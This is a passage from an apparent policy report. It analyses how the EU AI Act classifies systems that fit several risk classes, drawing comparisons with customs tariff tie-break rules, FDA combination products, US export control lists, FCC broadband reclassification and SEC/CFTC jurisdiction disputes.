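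Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies. They must record in writing the system's purpose, why it would otherwise be high-risk, which condition it meets and why it doesn't profile anyone. An authority that disagrees can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid them. DIHK wants companies that describe their systems honestly to be able to rely on their own assessment, with penalties only for deliberate misrepresentation. BSA asks for a transition period in which authorities would not treat honest mistakes as evasion. Some leniency makes sense while the rules are new. But a company that misclassifies its system in its own favour saves money, so leniency should depend on how seriously it took the assessment, which the written record would help to show.

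### How large the class is and what mistakes cost

Nobody can yet count high-risk systems from official records, because the duties for Annex III systems, including registration, start only in December 2027. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it expected 5 to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. In 2023 appliedAI, an organisation in Munich that helps companies adopt AI, classified 106 business systems under the proposed rules, covering functions such as marketing, purchasing and human resources. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and it couldn't reach a clear answer for the other 40%, so the high-risk share of its sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

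Neither figure describes the current high-risk class, because the 106 systems were not a random sample of European AI and appliedAI classified them before legislators had settled the final text of Article 6(3). The draft guidelines should make some unclear cases easier to classify. They confirm, for example, that software for judging the creditworthiness of companies isn't high-risk unless its provider intends it to evaluate people's personal finances. Cases that depend on "material influence" will probably stay unclear.

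We also learn little about general-purpose tools from a percentage of systems. An assistant with millions of users counts as one system, and so does a program that a single college uses for admissions. The Commission's reading of paragraph 12 could therefore affect a large share of the AI that people use while barely changing the percentage.

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate that compliance costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. Suppose 40 of 100 business tools have an unclear classification, the same share as in appliedAI's sample, and half of those 40 are really high-risk. If all 40 providers comply to be safe, 20 do so needlessly and together waste €477,000 to €808,000. If none comply, the 20 that should have complied save the same amount, and people face 20 high-risk systems without the required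 checks. The Commission's estimate doesn't include the harm this might do.

Which of the two errors is worse depends on how widely people use the system. If the checks on an exam-marking tool would save one student in a thousand from wrongly failing, compliance for a tool that marks 10,000 scripts would prevent ten wrong results, at €2,385 to €4,040 each. For a tool that marks 200 scripts, each wrong result prevented would cost about €119,000 to €202,000, so duties that are good value for a national exam board can be very poor value for a small college.

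These sums are for a tool with one known use. An assistant that becomes high-risk because its provider advertised it for every use could cost much more to make compliant, since the provider would have to prepare for listed uses as different as marking exams and assessing benefit claims. A start-up could not spread that cost over millions of customers, as a large company could.

A provider that complies needlessly pays for it, while students, job applicants and other members of the public bear most of the harm if the provider wrongly classifies its system as not high-risk. A company in doubt therefore has a reason to decide that its system isn't high-risk, unless it expects a penalty. If compliance cost €40,400 and the likely fine were €1 million, skipping compliance would be cheaper on average whenever the chance of a fine was below about 4%. DIHK's proposal to punish only deliberate misrepresentation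 would lower that chance for every company that could present its mistake as an honest one.

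## How customs, medicines and export law handle things that fit two classes

Under the AI Act, a system can usually belong to several classes, so a hiring chatbot can carry several sets of obligations. Customs law has to put each product in one class, because the importer pays a single rate of duty on it. Medicines and export law fall in between: officials pick one class for some purposes and apply the rules of both for others. All three fields have written rules for overlap and a long history of disputes over them.

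### The customs rules in order

Customs offices sort goods with the Harmonized System, a list that the World Customs Organization (WCO) maintains. The IMF says that more than 190 countries and economies use it and that it covers over 98% of the merchandise in international trade. The 2022 edition has 1,228 headings and 480 legal notes, according to the WCO's *Exploratory Study on a Possible Strategic Review of the Harmonized System*. Six general rules determine which heading a product gets (Swiss customs office BAZG, *General Rules for the Interpretation of the Harmonized System*, 2013).

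Rule 1 requires the classifier to read the headings and the legal notes. This settles easy cases, such as a fishing rod, which a heading names. Rule 2 extends the headings a little, so that an unfinished article counts as the finished one if it already has the finished article's essential character, and a heading for a material also covers mixtures containing it.

Rule 3, the tie-break rule, has three steps and applies only when a product seems, on a first reading, to fit two or more headings. Suppose a tariff has heading 10 for lamps and heading 20 for loudspeakers, and a firm imports a bedside lamp with a speaker in its base.

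1. The most specific heading wins. A heading for "lamps" would beat one for "household goods". Here this step doesn't help, because each heading describes only part of the product, and the rule treats such headings as equally specific.
2. A product made of several components goes under the heading for the one that gives it its essential character. If the speaker is a small extra, the product is a lamp.
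3. If neither component dominates, the product takes whichever heading comes last in numerical order. The lamp becomes a loudspeaker, because 20 is more than 10.

The last step picks whichever competing heading comes last in the tariff, regardless of what the product is. This always gives an answer, but it isn't quite neutral. The World Customs Organization (WCO) points out that chapters generally run from raw goods to finished ones and often end with broad residual headings, so choosing the last heading can cause serious problems. For one chapter of chemicals, a legal note requires customs to skip the first two steps and use the last heading, even if an earlier one describes the chemical better.

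Rule 4 places a product under the heading for the goods it most resembles. It looks like a fourth step for stubborn ties, but Smiszek, who wrote a detailed study of the rule, explains that it can never follow Rule 3, because the last-heading step has already ended every tie. Rule 4 deals with gaps. In 1990, for example, US customs officials had to classify an Australian bait that fishermen scatter to attract fish. No heading fitted, so they put it with fishing tackle, while admitting that the tackle heading seemed to cover only artificial bait. (Rule 5 covers cases and packaging, and Rule 6 repeats the whole exercise for subheadings.)

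Smiszek found fewer than 20 rulings that rested on Rule 4 among more than 200,000 in the US customs database. Officials rarely need the rule because the tariff is full of residual headings, such as "other articles of plastic". If one of these fits, resemblance doesn't matter. A pet carriage closely resembles a baby carriage, but US officials classed it under "other vehicles, not mechanically propelled". Each of these residual headings has a rate of duty, whereas the AI Act's residual class carries almost no obligations.

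### The X-Men case

Many customs disputes never reach the tie-break. In 1994 Toy Biz imported action figures of the X-Men and other Marvel Comics characters. The US Customs Service classed them as dolls, which carried a duty of 12%. Toy Biz wanted them classed as toys representing "animals or non-human creatures", which carried a duty of 6.8%.

In *Toy Biz, Inc. v. United States* (2003), Judge Barzilay held that Rule 3 did not apply to Wolverine, even though he has the body of a man and long claws that come out of his hands. The heading for "other toys" is a residual class, which covers every toy that is neither a doll nor a wheeled toy for riding. A figure that is a doll can't also be an "other toy", so the two headings are mutually exclusive and no tie was possible. The court had to decide the case under Rule 1, by working out the meaning of "dolls representing only human beings".

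Customs pointed out that the figures had heads, hair, muscles, a gender and a race, and that some had a disability, such as Professor X, who uses a wheelchair. Barzilay replied that a figure can resemble a human being without representing one. The official commentary on the tariff classes angels, robots and devils as non-human toys even if they look mostly human. On this reading, a single non-human feature keeps a figure from being a doll.

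That left Longshot, a character who looks like a young man with long blond hair. For him, the judge relied on the packaging, which described his extraordinary powers, and on the characters' reputation as mutants among people who know the comics. She added that a manufacturer could not avoid the doll class just by calling a toy non-human.

The residual heading had therefore removed the overlap, but the parties still argued, now about the vague word "representing" instead of which of two headings was more specific. Similar disputes could arise under the AI Act over phrases such as "material influence". The judge also treated the packaging much as the European Commission's draft guidelines treat a provider's advertising and terms.

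The ruling, the fourth opinion in the case, came about nine years after the imports. Four other cases had been pending its outcome. By then the duty on both dolls and other toys had fallen to zero, so the decision mattered mainly for refunds. *Quick Hits*, in the trade magazine Kidscreen, reported that Toy Biz would receive compensation after a six-year court battle.

### Printers that also copy

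The products in one World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute came closer to fitting two classes equally well. In 1996 the EU and other large traders agreed to abolish duties on a range of information technology. The EU later charged duty on some products that had gained extra functions: flat computer monitors that could also show video, set-top boxes that could record, and office machines that could print, scan, copy and sometimes fax. The United States, Japan and Taiwan complained. *Panel Report on EC–IT Products* (Conconi and Howse, 2012) puts the duties at up to 14% and the revenue at around €300 million a year.

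The dispute over office machines that both print and copy was the most direct test of Rule 3. Computer printers entered the EU duty-free under heading 8471, while one kind of photocopier was charged 6% under heading 9009. The EU argued that a machine fitted both headings if copying was at least as important as printing. It said that looking for the most specific heading didn't settle the choice, and neither did essential character, because the same print engine served every function. That left the last heading in numerical order, 9009, so on the EU's argument the importer owed 6%.

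The EU used speed to decide whether copying was important enough, and counted a machine as a copier if it could copy more than 12 black-and-white pages a minute. The WTO panel in *European Communities and its Member States* (2010) rejected this as a sufficient test. These machines usually print and copy at the same speed, so copying speed is little help in deciding what a machine is mainly for.

The panel then read the photocopier heading as covering only older, analogue machines, which shine light on a page and project its image onto a drum. A digital machine that first scans the page fell outside that heading, so there was no tie and the panel did not need the last-heading step. Conconi and Howse note that this left open what the panel would have done if both headings had applied.

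The panel did not hold that all such machines had to be duty-free. Officials were to assess each model's design and intended use from its objective characteristics, rather than from how buyers used it. Similarly, an extra function did not by itself end duty-free treatment for the set-top boxes, though enough extra functions could make the box a different product.

Before the ruling, the countries that run the Harmonized System had already tried another solution, moving machines that print, copy and fax under a revised heading in the 2007 edition. The change followed long disagreement about the old headings, and the EU called it a hard-fought compromise. The WTO panel noted that revisions come every four to six years, so a new kind of product can wait a long time for its own heading.

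The ruling didn't end the dispute. The EU had ordered duties on some of these machines as early as 1999. In October 2010 it told the WTO that it would comply, according to the European Commission, and in June 2011 it removed the duty on many devices. But Conconi and Howse report that it kept a 2.2% duty on machines whose principal function was digital copying, and that an EU customs committee again proposed copying speed as the decisive test. The three complainants were still dissatisfied.

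### What the customs rules cost

The two cases were slow, but they are a poor guide to how often the rules fail, because lawyers write about hard cases and easy ones don't reach court. The 200,000 US rulings are a better sign of how the system copes with doubt. Most are officials' answers to importers' questions, so they show how much the system depends on importers being able to ask.

Officials don't always agree on a classification. Customs offices in some EU countries classified the office machines differently from the Commission, and at least one US port director contradicted headquarters. Smiszek thinks it isn't unusual for two experienced classifiers to reach different answers that are both legally defensible.

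The rules are also hard to use. More than half of respondents to the WCO's survey had trouble understanding how to apply them, and close to a quarter said they rarely used them. The WCO's *Explanatory Notes*, the official commentary on each heading, is available only by subscription. Importers too small to afford the subscription and a specialist may guess at the classification.

Companies can also game unclear categories. Some respondents to the WCO complained that "essential character" made it easier to alter a product slightly and claim a different heading, and that vague rules let companies pass off fraud as an honest mistake. The risk depends partly on how the law resolves doubt. In an earlier WTO case about chicken that was both frozen and salted, the appeal judges held that the complaining countries had only to show that it could fit the heading with the lower duty. Conconi and Howse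 warn that if ambiguity always leads to the lower duty, companies have a reason to design ambiguous products.

### Drugs, devices and cosmetics

Misclassifying a medical product can do more harm than charging the wrong rate of duty, and US law doesn't rely on a single tie-break. A common overlap is the drug-coated stent, a small tube that holds an artery open and releases a drug to stop the artery from narrowing again. The tube is a medical device and the coating is a drug, so the law calls the stent a combination product, meaning one that combines at least two of a drug, a device and a biological product such as a vaccine.

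The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate centres for drugs, devices and biological products. When a product combines these, the FDA chooses the lead centre under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act by the product's "primary mode of action", the one expected to contribute most to the overall treatment. The device centre leads on a drug-coated stent because the stent's primary action is holding the artery open, while the drug centre leads on a syringe sold already filled with a drug.

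If the FDA can't tell which of a product's actions is primary, it looks for a centre that already handles combination products with similar questions of safety and effectiveness. If there isn't one, it chooses the centre with the most expertise in the product's main risks. This is like the customs test of essential character, but the last step is more sensible than the one in customs, which is to choose the tariff heading with the higher number.

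A company unsure which class its product belongs to can ask the FDA for a formal designation. The agency has 60 days to answer, and if it misses the deadline, the company's own recommendation stands.

The designation is a tie-break that decides who leads the review, but much of the substantive law for the other part of the product still applies. The stent's manufacturer, for example, has to meet manufacturing requirements for both drugs and devices, although the FDA lets it combine them to avoid some duplication.

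A different problem arises when a product has only one part but fits two definitions. Genus Medical Technologies sold a barium sulfate liquid that patients take to make their digestive tract show up on an X-ray. The definition of a drug covers almost anything intended to diagnose or treat disease. The definition of a device is narrower and excludes products that achieve their main purpose through chemical action in the body. The FDA accepted that the barium liquid seemed to be a device, but it regulated other imaging liquids as drugs and wanted to treat this one the same way. It argued that it could choose how to regulate a product that met both definitions.

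In *Genus Medical Technologies v. FDA* (2021), a divided federal appeals court disagreed with the FDA. Nearly every device also meets the broad definition of a drug, so the FDA's reading would have let it choose to regulate almost any device under the heavier drug rules. The court held that, combination products aside, a product that meets the device definition must be regulated as a device. The first step of customs Rule 3 follows the same principle, that the more specific class takes priority over the more general one.

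The ruling gave companies a clearer answer, but it forced the FDA to reconsider products that it had long regulated as drugs. In December 2022, about 20 months after the ruling, Congress reversed the result for Genus's barium liquid by passing a law that declared contrast agents to be drugs and not devices.

Under US law, a product that fits the definitions of both a drug and a cosmetic is treated as both and must meet both sets of requirements. An anti-dandruff shampoo is a cosmetic because it cleans hair and a drug because it treats dandruff. Fluoride toothpaste and moisturisers sold as sun protection also fall into both classes. This works because the two sets of requirements rarely conflict. For example, a manufacturer can list the active ingredient as drug law requires and the remaining ingredients after it.

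The EU is more protective when a product might be either a medicine or something else, such as a food supplement. Under Article 2(2) of Directive 2001/83/EC, medicines law applies in cases of doubt, so a company can't avoid authorisation by pointing out that its product is also a food. But authorisation is expensive, and officials who classify products as medicines too readily could drive harmless ones off the market.

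The EU's Court of Justice has limited that risk. In 2007 it held that Germany was wrong to treat capsules of garlic powder as a medicine. Two years later, in *Hecht-Pharma*, a case about capsules of fermented red rice, it held that the doubt rule applies only if there is scientific proof that the product works as a medicine. An authority must therefore show that a product meets the definition of a medicine before it can use the rule to settle which law governs. National authorities can still reach different conclusions, so the same capsule may be a medicine in one member state and a food in another.

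These disputes sometimes reach the courts, but a company that needs the regulator's approval has good reason to settle the question with the regulator first. Going to court can also achieve little, as Genus found when Congress changed the law.

### Military and civilian exports

US export law covers many dual-use systems, meaning products with both civil and military uses. The State Department controls the military items on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department runs the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use goods and some less sensitive military ones.

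An exporter checks the two US control lists in a fixed order. The first check is whether the product is on the Munitions List, and the second is whether it is a part "specially designed" for something on that list. If either is true, the search ends. Otherwise the exporter checks the Commerce list, first the entries for military and space items and then the rest. A bracket made only for a fighter jet may fall under the Munitions List, but an ordinary bolt in the same jet doesn't.

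The order breaks ties because the stricter list comes first, and a product found there is not checked against the second. This favours control over ease of export. An exporter may need a State Department licence for a part of little military value, and may lose a customer who can buy something similar elsewhere without waiting for one.

An exporter that can't tell which list applies can send the State Department a commodity jurisdiction request. The department consults the Defense and Commerce Departments and gives a binding answer. If it hasn't decided after 45 days, the exporter can ask it to speed up, but the exporter's own view doesn't take effect by default. The Commerce Department also classifies products on request, but its answer doesn't establish that a product is off the Munitions List, so an exporter that relies on that answer alone can still break the law.

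Lawsuits over these classifications are rare, but that is little evidence of whether exporters are satisfied, because the Arms Export Control Act bars courts from reviewing the government's decision to designate something as a military item. Congress gave up this outside check to keep the decisions fast and secret.

Products under Commerce's control that fit no entry go into a residual class called EAR99, which holds most ordinary consumer goods. An exporter can usually ship them without a licence, but needs one to send them to an embargoed country or a blacklisted buyer, or if it knows they will help someone build missiles or chemical weapons. These checks depend on the buyer and the use, so they can catch a dangerous sale of a product that nobody thought to list. The AI Act imposes no comparable duty for systems in its residual class, though its prohibitions still apply to anyone who puts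 such a system to a banned use.

### Which conditions hold for AI

All three fields depend on an authority that can settle a doubtful case before anyone is punished. AI law only partly provides this. South Korea's ministry must say within a fixed time whether a system is high-impact, but the EU's draft guidelines set no deadline for answering providers.

Legislators could add a deadline quite easily, but copying the FDA's version would be risky. If the provider's own answer stood whenever an authority was late, too many requests to a small office would let many high-risk systems avoid that classification. The export model, in which a late answer can be hurried but the stricter rules remain in place, is safer for the public and harder on the provider. National AI authorities will probably disagree about chat assistants, as EU customs offices did about printers despite having a common tariff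 and a Commission that could issue binding rules.

A ruling is most useful if the product doesn't change after the official examines it. The court in the X-Men case could look at samples of the figures. A ruling on an AI system can cover only the version and sales materials that the provider submitted. This limit is one reason the FDA has separate rules for software updates.

A tie-break rule must also keep people protected when it rules out one of the two classes. Customs law does this because the tariff mostly determines how much an importer owes. If a doll is reclassified as an "other toy", the importer pays less duty, but the doll's paint must still meet safety rules that don't depend on the tariff. Export law does it by applying the stricter list.

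A "stricter class wins" rule is harmless only where the stricter class includes everything the other one requires, or where the other duties survive separately, as they do in Vietnam. The main duties in the AI Act don't meet the first condition. If the hiring chatbot had to be classed only as a high-risk system, applicants might never learn that they were talking to a machine. If it were classed only as a system that talks to people, nobody would have to test whether it marked down foreign names. Each class protects against something different, as with the anti-dandruff shampoo, so the Act is right to apply both sets of duties.

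Having two bodies carry out the same assessment of the same system achieves little. A law can choose one reviewer and still keep both sets of requirements, as the FDA's lead centre shows. The EU's 2026 amendment moved in this direction with its rule on which assessment procedure applies to a system that is high-risk by both routes.

The tests of essential character and primary mode of action also require a product to have one main job. A stent has one and a bedside lamp usually does, but a general chat assistant doesn't. Even if it did, that job would be the wrong basis for classifying it. Suppose an assistant has 10 million conversations a month and 2% of them involve marking exams. Under any test of principal use, it would count as a writing and search tool and escape the high-risk class, even though 200,000 conversations a month could affect somebody's grade. Customs officials can ignore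 a minor function because they only need a fair rate of duty for the whole machine, but an official concerned with harm has to consider it because the danger may lie there.

The AI Act avoids this mistake because its test is whether a system's intended purpose *includes* a listed use. Classification is harder when the provider has left that purpose unclear. Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines resolves most of that doubt against the provider, much as the EU's medicines rule resolves doubt in favour of medicines law. The chicken case suggests that this approach is better, since providers who gained from ambiguity would have an incentive to write ambiguous terms.

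The Commission could follow the red rice case to settle whether a high-risk use has to be feasible, which paragraph 12 leaves unclear. An authority would first have to show that the assistant could do the task, as a medicines authority has to show that a capsule works as a medicine. A provider would then not bear high-risk duties for uses that existed only in its advertising.

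## Long disputes over internet access and financial contracts

Customs and export officials can look up a written rule when a product fits two classes. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone, broadcast and internet companies, had no such rule for internet access, and it reversed its classification three times between 2002 and 2024. US financial law had a rule for contracts that fit two classes, but exchanges and regulators still went to court repeatedly over new products.

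### Carriers and information services

Congress created the two telecoms classes in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. A company provides a telecommunications service if it sells the public transmission of information of the customer's choosing, between points the customer chooses, without changing the information's form or content. It provides an information service if it offers a way to store, process, retrieve or otherwise handle information "via telecommunications". An ordinary phone call is a telecommunications service, and a website that stores people's photos is an information service. But every information service involves some transmission, so a company that sells internet access could plausibly be providing either or both.

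The choice matters because a company that provides a telecommunications service is a common carrier, as a railway is. The Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), a federal appeals ruling on broadband, lists the main duties of a common carrier. A carrier must charge reasonable rates without discriminating between customers, let other carriers connect to its network, and pay into a "universal service" fund, which subsidises connections for rural areas and poor households. A company that provides only an information service has none of these duties.

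The FCC's *Report to Congress* (1998) treated telecommunications services and information services as mutually exclusive and classified products by what the customer buys. Internet customers want to browse and retrieve files, so the FCC classed the whole product as an information service. The Act didn't clearly require this all-or-nothing choice. It treats a company as a common carrier "only to the extent that" it provides telecommunications services, so a regulator could have applied carrier duties to the transmission alone.

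At first, leaving internet providers out of the universal service fund cost it little, because they took in about $5 billion in 1997, compared with $100 billion for long-distance calls. The classes were also easy to apply, because most people reached the internet by phoning their provider over another company's line. In 1998 the FCC classed DSL, a faster way of sending data over phone lines, as a telecommunications service. The phone company sold the transmission, a separate firm sold the internet access, and each business had its own class.

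### Broadband changes class

Cable companies upset this arrangement by selling internet access over wires they owned. In 2002 the FCC called the combination a single, integrated information service. The Ninth Circuit, another appeals court, disagreed and put cable broadband partly in each class, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Reinstates FCC's Decision Classifying Cable Modem Service as an Information Service* (2005). That would have exposed the cable companies to some carrier duties. In 2005 the Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit, six to three, in *National Cable & Telecommunications Assn. v. Brand X Internet Services* (Brand X).

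The judges disagreed about what it means to "offer" something. The majority compared broadband to a car, whose parts work together and which customers buy as one thing. The law firm's *Supreme Court Says Broadband Cable Lines Need Not Be Shared with Competing ISPs* (2005) contrasts the car with pizza and pizza delivery, which are separate even if one shop provides both. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought a cable company could not sell internet access without also offering the transmission.

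The majority found the word ambiguous and accepted the FCC's reading without deciding whether it was the best one. It relied on the Chevron doctrine, which required courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. It added that the FCC could change its interpretation later if it gave adequate reasons.

The FCC wanted "net neutrality" rules, which stop internet providers from blocking or discriminating against lawful websites and services. It twice tried to impose these requirements without changing broadband's legal class, first in a 2008 order against the cable company Comcast and then in general rules in 2010. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many cases about federal agencies, threw out the Comcast order in 2010. In 2014 it rejected the core of the general rules, holding that the FCC could impose such duties only on common carriers. The FCC then reclassified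 broadband as a common carrier service so that it could impose them.

| FCC decision | Class | President | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable only) | Information service | George W. Bush | Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | Obama | D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2016 |
| 2017 | Information service | Trump | D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2019 |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service | Biden | Sixth Circuit struck it down in 2025 |

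To impose a few carrier duties on broadband, the FCC had to place it in the carrier class, which also included many duties the FCC didn't want to impose, such as price regulation. The FCC then used forbearance, its power to decline to apply parts of the Act. By the government's own account, the 2024 order gave up "the bulk" of the carrier rules.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court abolished Chevron deference in Loper Bright. The Sixth Circuit therefore had to decide for itself how best to read the 1996 Act, and it classified broadband as an "information service". The judges relied mainly on the phrase "offering of a capability". On their reading, a broadband company meets that definition even if it doesn't store or process anything, because customers can use the connection to retrieve a film from Netflix's computers. The FCC objected that the same reasoning would make phone service an information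 service, since callers obtain information from each other. The court replied that "information" in this definition means something recorded, such as computer data, rather than what a person knows.

The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) says net neutrality now falls to the states unless Congress or the Supreme Court steps in. California, Washington and New York already have their own measures, and the FCC probably can't override them because it has little authority over information services. Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review of FCC Open Internet Rules* (2025) announced in August 2025 that the advocacy groups that had defended the federal rules had decided not to appeal. One of their lawyers said the groups expected to bring the question to the Supreme Court in a future case, according to a release quoted in Broadband Breakfast's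 *Public Interest Groups Won't Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025).

### Phone calls over the internet

The FCC handled internet telephony differently. In its 1998 report, it considered calls between two computers and didn't think the internet provider was selling telecommunications, since the provider might not even know that its customer was talking to someone. "Phone-to-phone" calls were harder to classify because they looked just like any other phone call to the customer. The caller used an ordinary handset and dialled an ordinary number, and the company used the internet only to carry the call in between.

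The FCC said that such services seemed to belong in the telecommunications class but declined to rule. It wanted evidence about individual services and feared that new technology would quickly make its provisional definition outdated. It also worried that if the services were left outside the class, phone companies could send their traffic over the internet to avoid paying into the universal service fund, leaving fewer companies to support it.

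Converge Digest's *FCC Rules AT&T's Internet Telephony is Subject to Access Charges* (2004) reports that the FCC classified AT&T's phone-to-phone internet calls as telecommunications, so AT&T owed the fees that long-distance companies pay to local ones. The ruling did not settle how to classify services such as Vonage, whose customers plug a phone into their broadband connection. Congress had postponed any reform, and according to Internet News' *Congress Hangs Up on VoIP for 2004*, the FCC would have to fit internet telephony into one of the two existing classes.

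The FCC avoided the choice by defining a group of "interconnected" services, whose customers can both call ordinary phone numbers and receive calls from them, and giving their providers duties one at a time. In 2005 it required these companies to connect emergency calls and to make lawful wiretaps possible. In 2006 it required them to start paying into the universal service fund. In 2007 it told them to protect customers' call records and to let people keep their numbers when they switched companies. The FCC could impose these duties because some of its powers didn't depend on the two classes. For example, it can require payments to the fund from companies that provide telecommunications without being common carriers.

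This protected callers while the legal question remained open, but it left the states unsure what they could regulate. Minnesota tried to apply its telephone rules to the cable company Charter. In 2018 the Eighth Circuit held that Charter's internet phone service was an information service, so the state couldn't regulate it. The ruling settled the question for only one company in one part of the country. At the start of 2025, almost 27 years after its report, the FCC still hadn't classified interconnected services.

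### A contract that was both a future and a security

Two agencies divide the regulation of US financial markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities, such as shares and bonds, which companies mostly sell to raise money. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, in which two parties agree on the price of a later trade. If someone agrees to buy 1,000 gallons of orange juice at $1 a gallon and the price rises to $1.50, the seller usually pays the buyer the $500 difference instead of delivering the juice.

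In 1988 the Philadelphia Stock Exchange asked the SEC for permission to trade a new contract called an index participation, and two other exchanges followed. Suppose a share index stands at 300 and each contract is worth 100 times the index. The buyer pays $30,000 upfront. If the index has reached 330 on a quarterly payout day, the buyer can collect $33,000, and in the meantime the seller makes payments that match the dividends on the shares. To the buyer this looks like a stake in a fund that owns the shares. But the seller needn't own any shares and has promised to pay the value of an index on a future date, as the seller of an index future does.

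The SEC approved the contracts in April 1989, and trading began in May. Two Chicago futures exchanges sued, with the CFTC's support. In *Chicago Mercantile Exchange v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1989), Judge Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit described the task as deciding "whether tetrahedrons belong in square or round holes". The court concluded that the contracts were both securities and futures, and that neither agency's description was wrong.

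If something is both a security and a future, the CFTC is its only regulator, unless it is also an option on a security (the right to buy or sell the security at a set price), in which case the SEC is. Index participations weren't options, so the SEC had no power to approve them, and the court set aside the SEC's approval in August.

The SEC's lawyer argued that the CFTC could have approved the contracts in 1987 but lost the chance once the SEC acted. The court replied that a contract can't stop being a future because another agency acted first. The SEC also warned that the product would disappear if only futures exchanges could offer it. The judges doubted this, since some exchange would surely offer anything investors found useful.

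The SEC's warning proved more accurate. The stock exchanges had to stop trading index participations, and futures exchanges never succeeded with them. The stock exchanges asked the Supreme Court to review the case. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition* opposed the request, and the Court refused to hear the case in 1990. The American Stock Exchange then helped to design a fund that tracked the same kind of index but owned the shares, which made it clearly a security. The fund, called the SPDR, began trading in January 1993 and became one of the largest funds in the world. The ruling delayed this kind of investment by a few years. It may also have improved it, since SPDR investors own part of a pool of shares and don't depend on a seller's promise.

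The same court had heard a similar dispute seven years earlier, over options on mortgage-backed securities. The agencies had tried to settle that dispute by agreement, and Congress wrote their agreement into law in 1982. Easterbrook thought this left the underlying problem in place. Exchanges make money by inventing contracts that differ from existing ones, so new products will keep appearing at any border between two agencies. He saw only two lasting remedies, merging the agencies or clearly separating their functions in the statute, and he considered the second hard to achieve. In the late 1990s the court decided another dispute, *Board of Trade of the City of Chicago v. SEC*, over futures on two Dow Jones share indexes.

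### Security futures and digital assets

The 1982 agreement had also banned futures on individual shares, partly because the agencies couldn't settle who should regulate them. Congress lifted the ban in 2000 by creating a hybrid class, the "security future," which is legally both a security and a future. Both agencies regulate it. The class also includes futures on narrow share indexes, such as those with nine or fewer companies, while the CFTC alone regulates futures on broad ones. The two agencies still had to write joint rules defining a narrow index, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (2001) commented on them in a letter.

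The hybrid class worked legally because nobody had to prove that a future on a company's shares was only a security or only a futures contract. The contracts were less successful commercially. Trading began in 2002, and OneChicago, the last US exchange that specialised in them, closed in 2020. Traders had to satisfy two sets of rules, but they could also buy options that served much the same purpose, so it's hard to tell how much of the failure was due to double regulation.

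Digital tokens reopened the dispute over how to classify financial contracts. The SEC sued the company Ripple in 2020 for selling its XRP token without registering it as a security. In 2023 a judge held that Ripple's direct sales to institutions counted as sales of securities, but its sales to anonymous buyers on exchanges did not. The same token could therefore be subject to securities law in some sales but not others. The case didn't end until August 2025.

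Congress has started to classify crypto tokens by statute. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 covers payment stablecoins, whose issuers promise to redeem them for a fixed amount of money. Under the Act, a stablecoin from a licensed issuer is neither a security nor a commodity, and banking regulators do most of the supervision. The Act removes the overlap between securities and commodities law for these stablecoins by creating a separate class with its own duties.

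That same month, the House of Representatives passed a broader bill, the CLARITY Act. The House version gave the CFTC authority over most trading in "digital commodities", meaning tokens whose value comes from the use of a blockchain, and left the SEC in charge of sales that raise money for a token's issuer. It also provided that a token doesn't become a security just because its issuer first sold it as part of an investment deal. That would answer the question in the Ripple case, but companies could still argue about where a token's value comes from.

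### Why the disputes lasted

All these disputes began because the legal categories had very different consequences, which made a lawsuit over a definition worth its cost. A broadband company was either a common carrier or almost free of FCC regulation, and the SEC either had jurisdiction over a contract or did not.

These disputes lasted because a decision in one case didn't settle the next. In telecoms, no rule determined which class prevailed when a product included both transmission and information processing. As long as courts deferred to the FCC, each new majority of commissioners could change the classification. Finance had a tie-break rule, and it ended the index participation case four months after the SEC's approval. But the rule applied only to futures, and the statute didn't define a future, so exchanges could reopen the argument with every new design. A tie-break rule works much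 better when people agree on what fits each class.

A rival explanation is that these were policy disputes that would have arisen under any definitions. The broadband record strongly supports it. The two definitions stayed the same while the FCC's reading of them changed with the party in the White House. The FCC also tried to impose net neutrality before it reclassified broadband, so it chose the classification to get the policy. After the Sixth Circuit settled the classification, supporters of net neutrality turned to the states.

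Policy explains less about the financial cases. In 1989 two federal agencies opposed each other over a product that neither political party cared much about. The futures exchanges had a commercial motive to stop three competitors. But without the exclusive jurisdiction rule, the SEC's approval could have stood even if the contracts were also futures, so the lawsuit would have been much less likely to remove them from the market.

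The FCC also applied the same statute to internet telephony. Companies and states disagreed about policy there too, but the FCC added duties over several years without repeatedly reversing itself, which suggests that the all-or-nothing choice made the broadband dispute worse. The comparison is imperfect because hardly anyone opposes emergency calls, while net neutrality divided the parties. The most likely explanation is that people disagreed about broadband policy, and the statute's two classes turned a disagreement about a few duties into repeated disputes over all of them.

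Most duties in the AI Act are cumulative, but high-risk status is all or nothing, so a long dispute is most likely over the boundary of that class. The argument over paragraph 12 already involves both what the text means and a policy question, whether the provider or the customer should pay for the checks. A future Commission could rewrite its guidelines, much as new FCC majorities reclassified broadband. But it would have less freedom than the FCC to keep changing them, because the Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

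European legislators could also copy the FCC's approach to internet telephony and attach a narrow duty to a function. For example, they could require the provider of any assistant that schools use for marking to give those schools its test results, whether or not the assistant is high-risk. Schools would then get some of the information they need while the argument over classification continued.

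## Systems that change after they are classified

The index participations that went to court in 1989 had fixed terms, so judges could classify them once. An AI system may be a different product a month after it goes on sale. Its provider can retrain it, a customer can adapt it, and employees can start using it for work that nobody mentioned at the time of purchase. The AI Act has different rules for each kind of change, but all of them require someone to judge whether the system is still the one the provider assessed.

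### Updates by the provider

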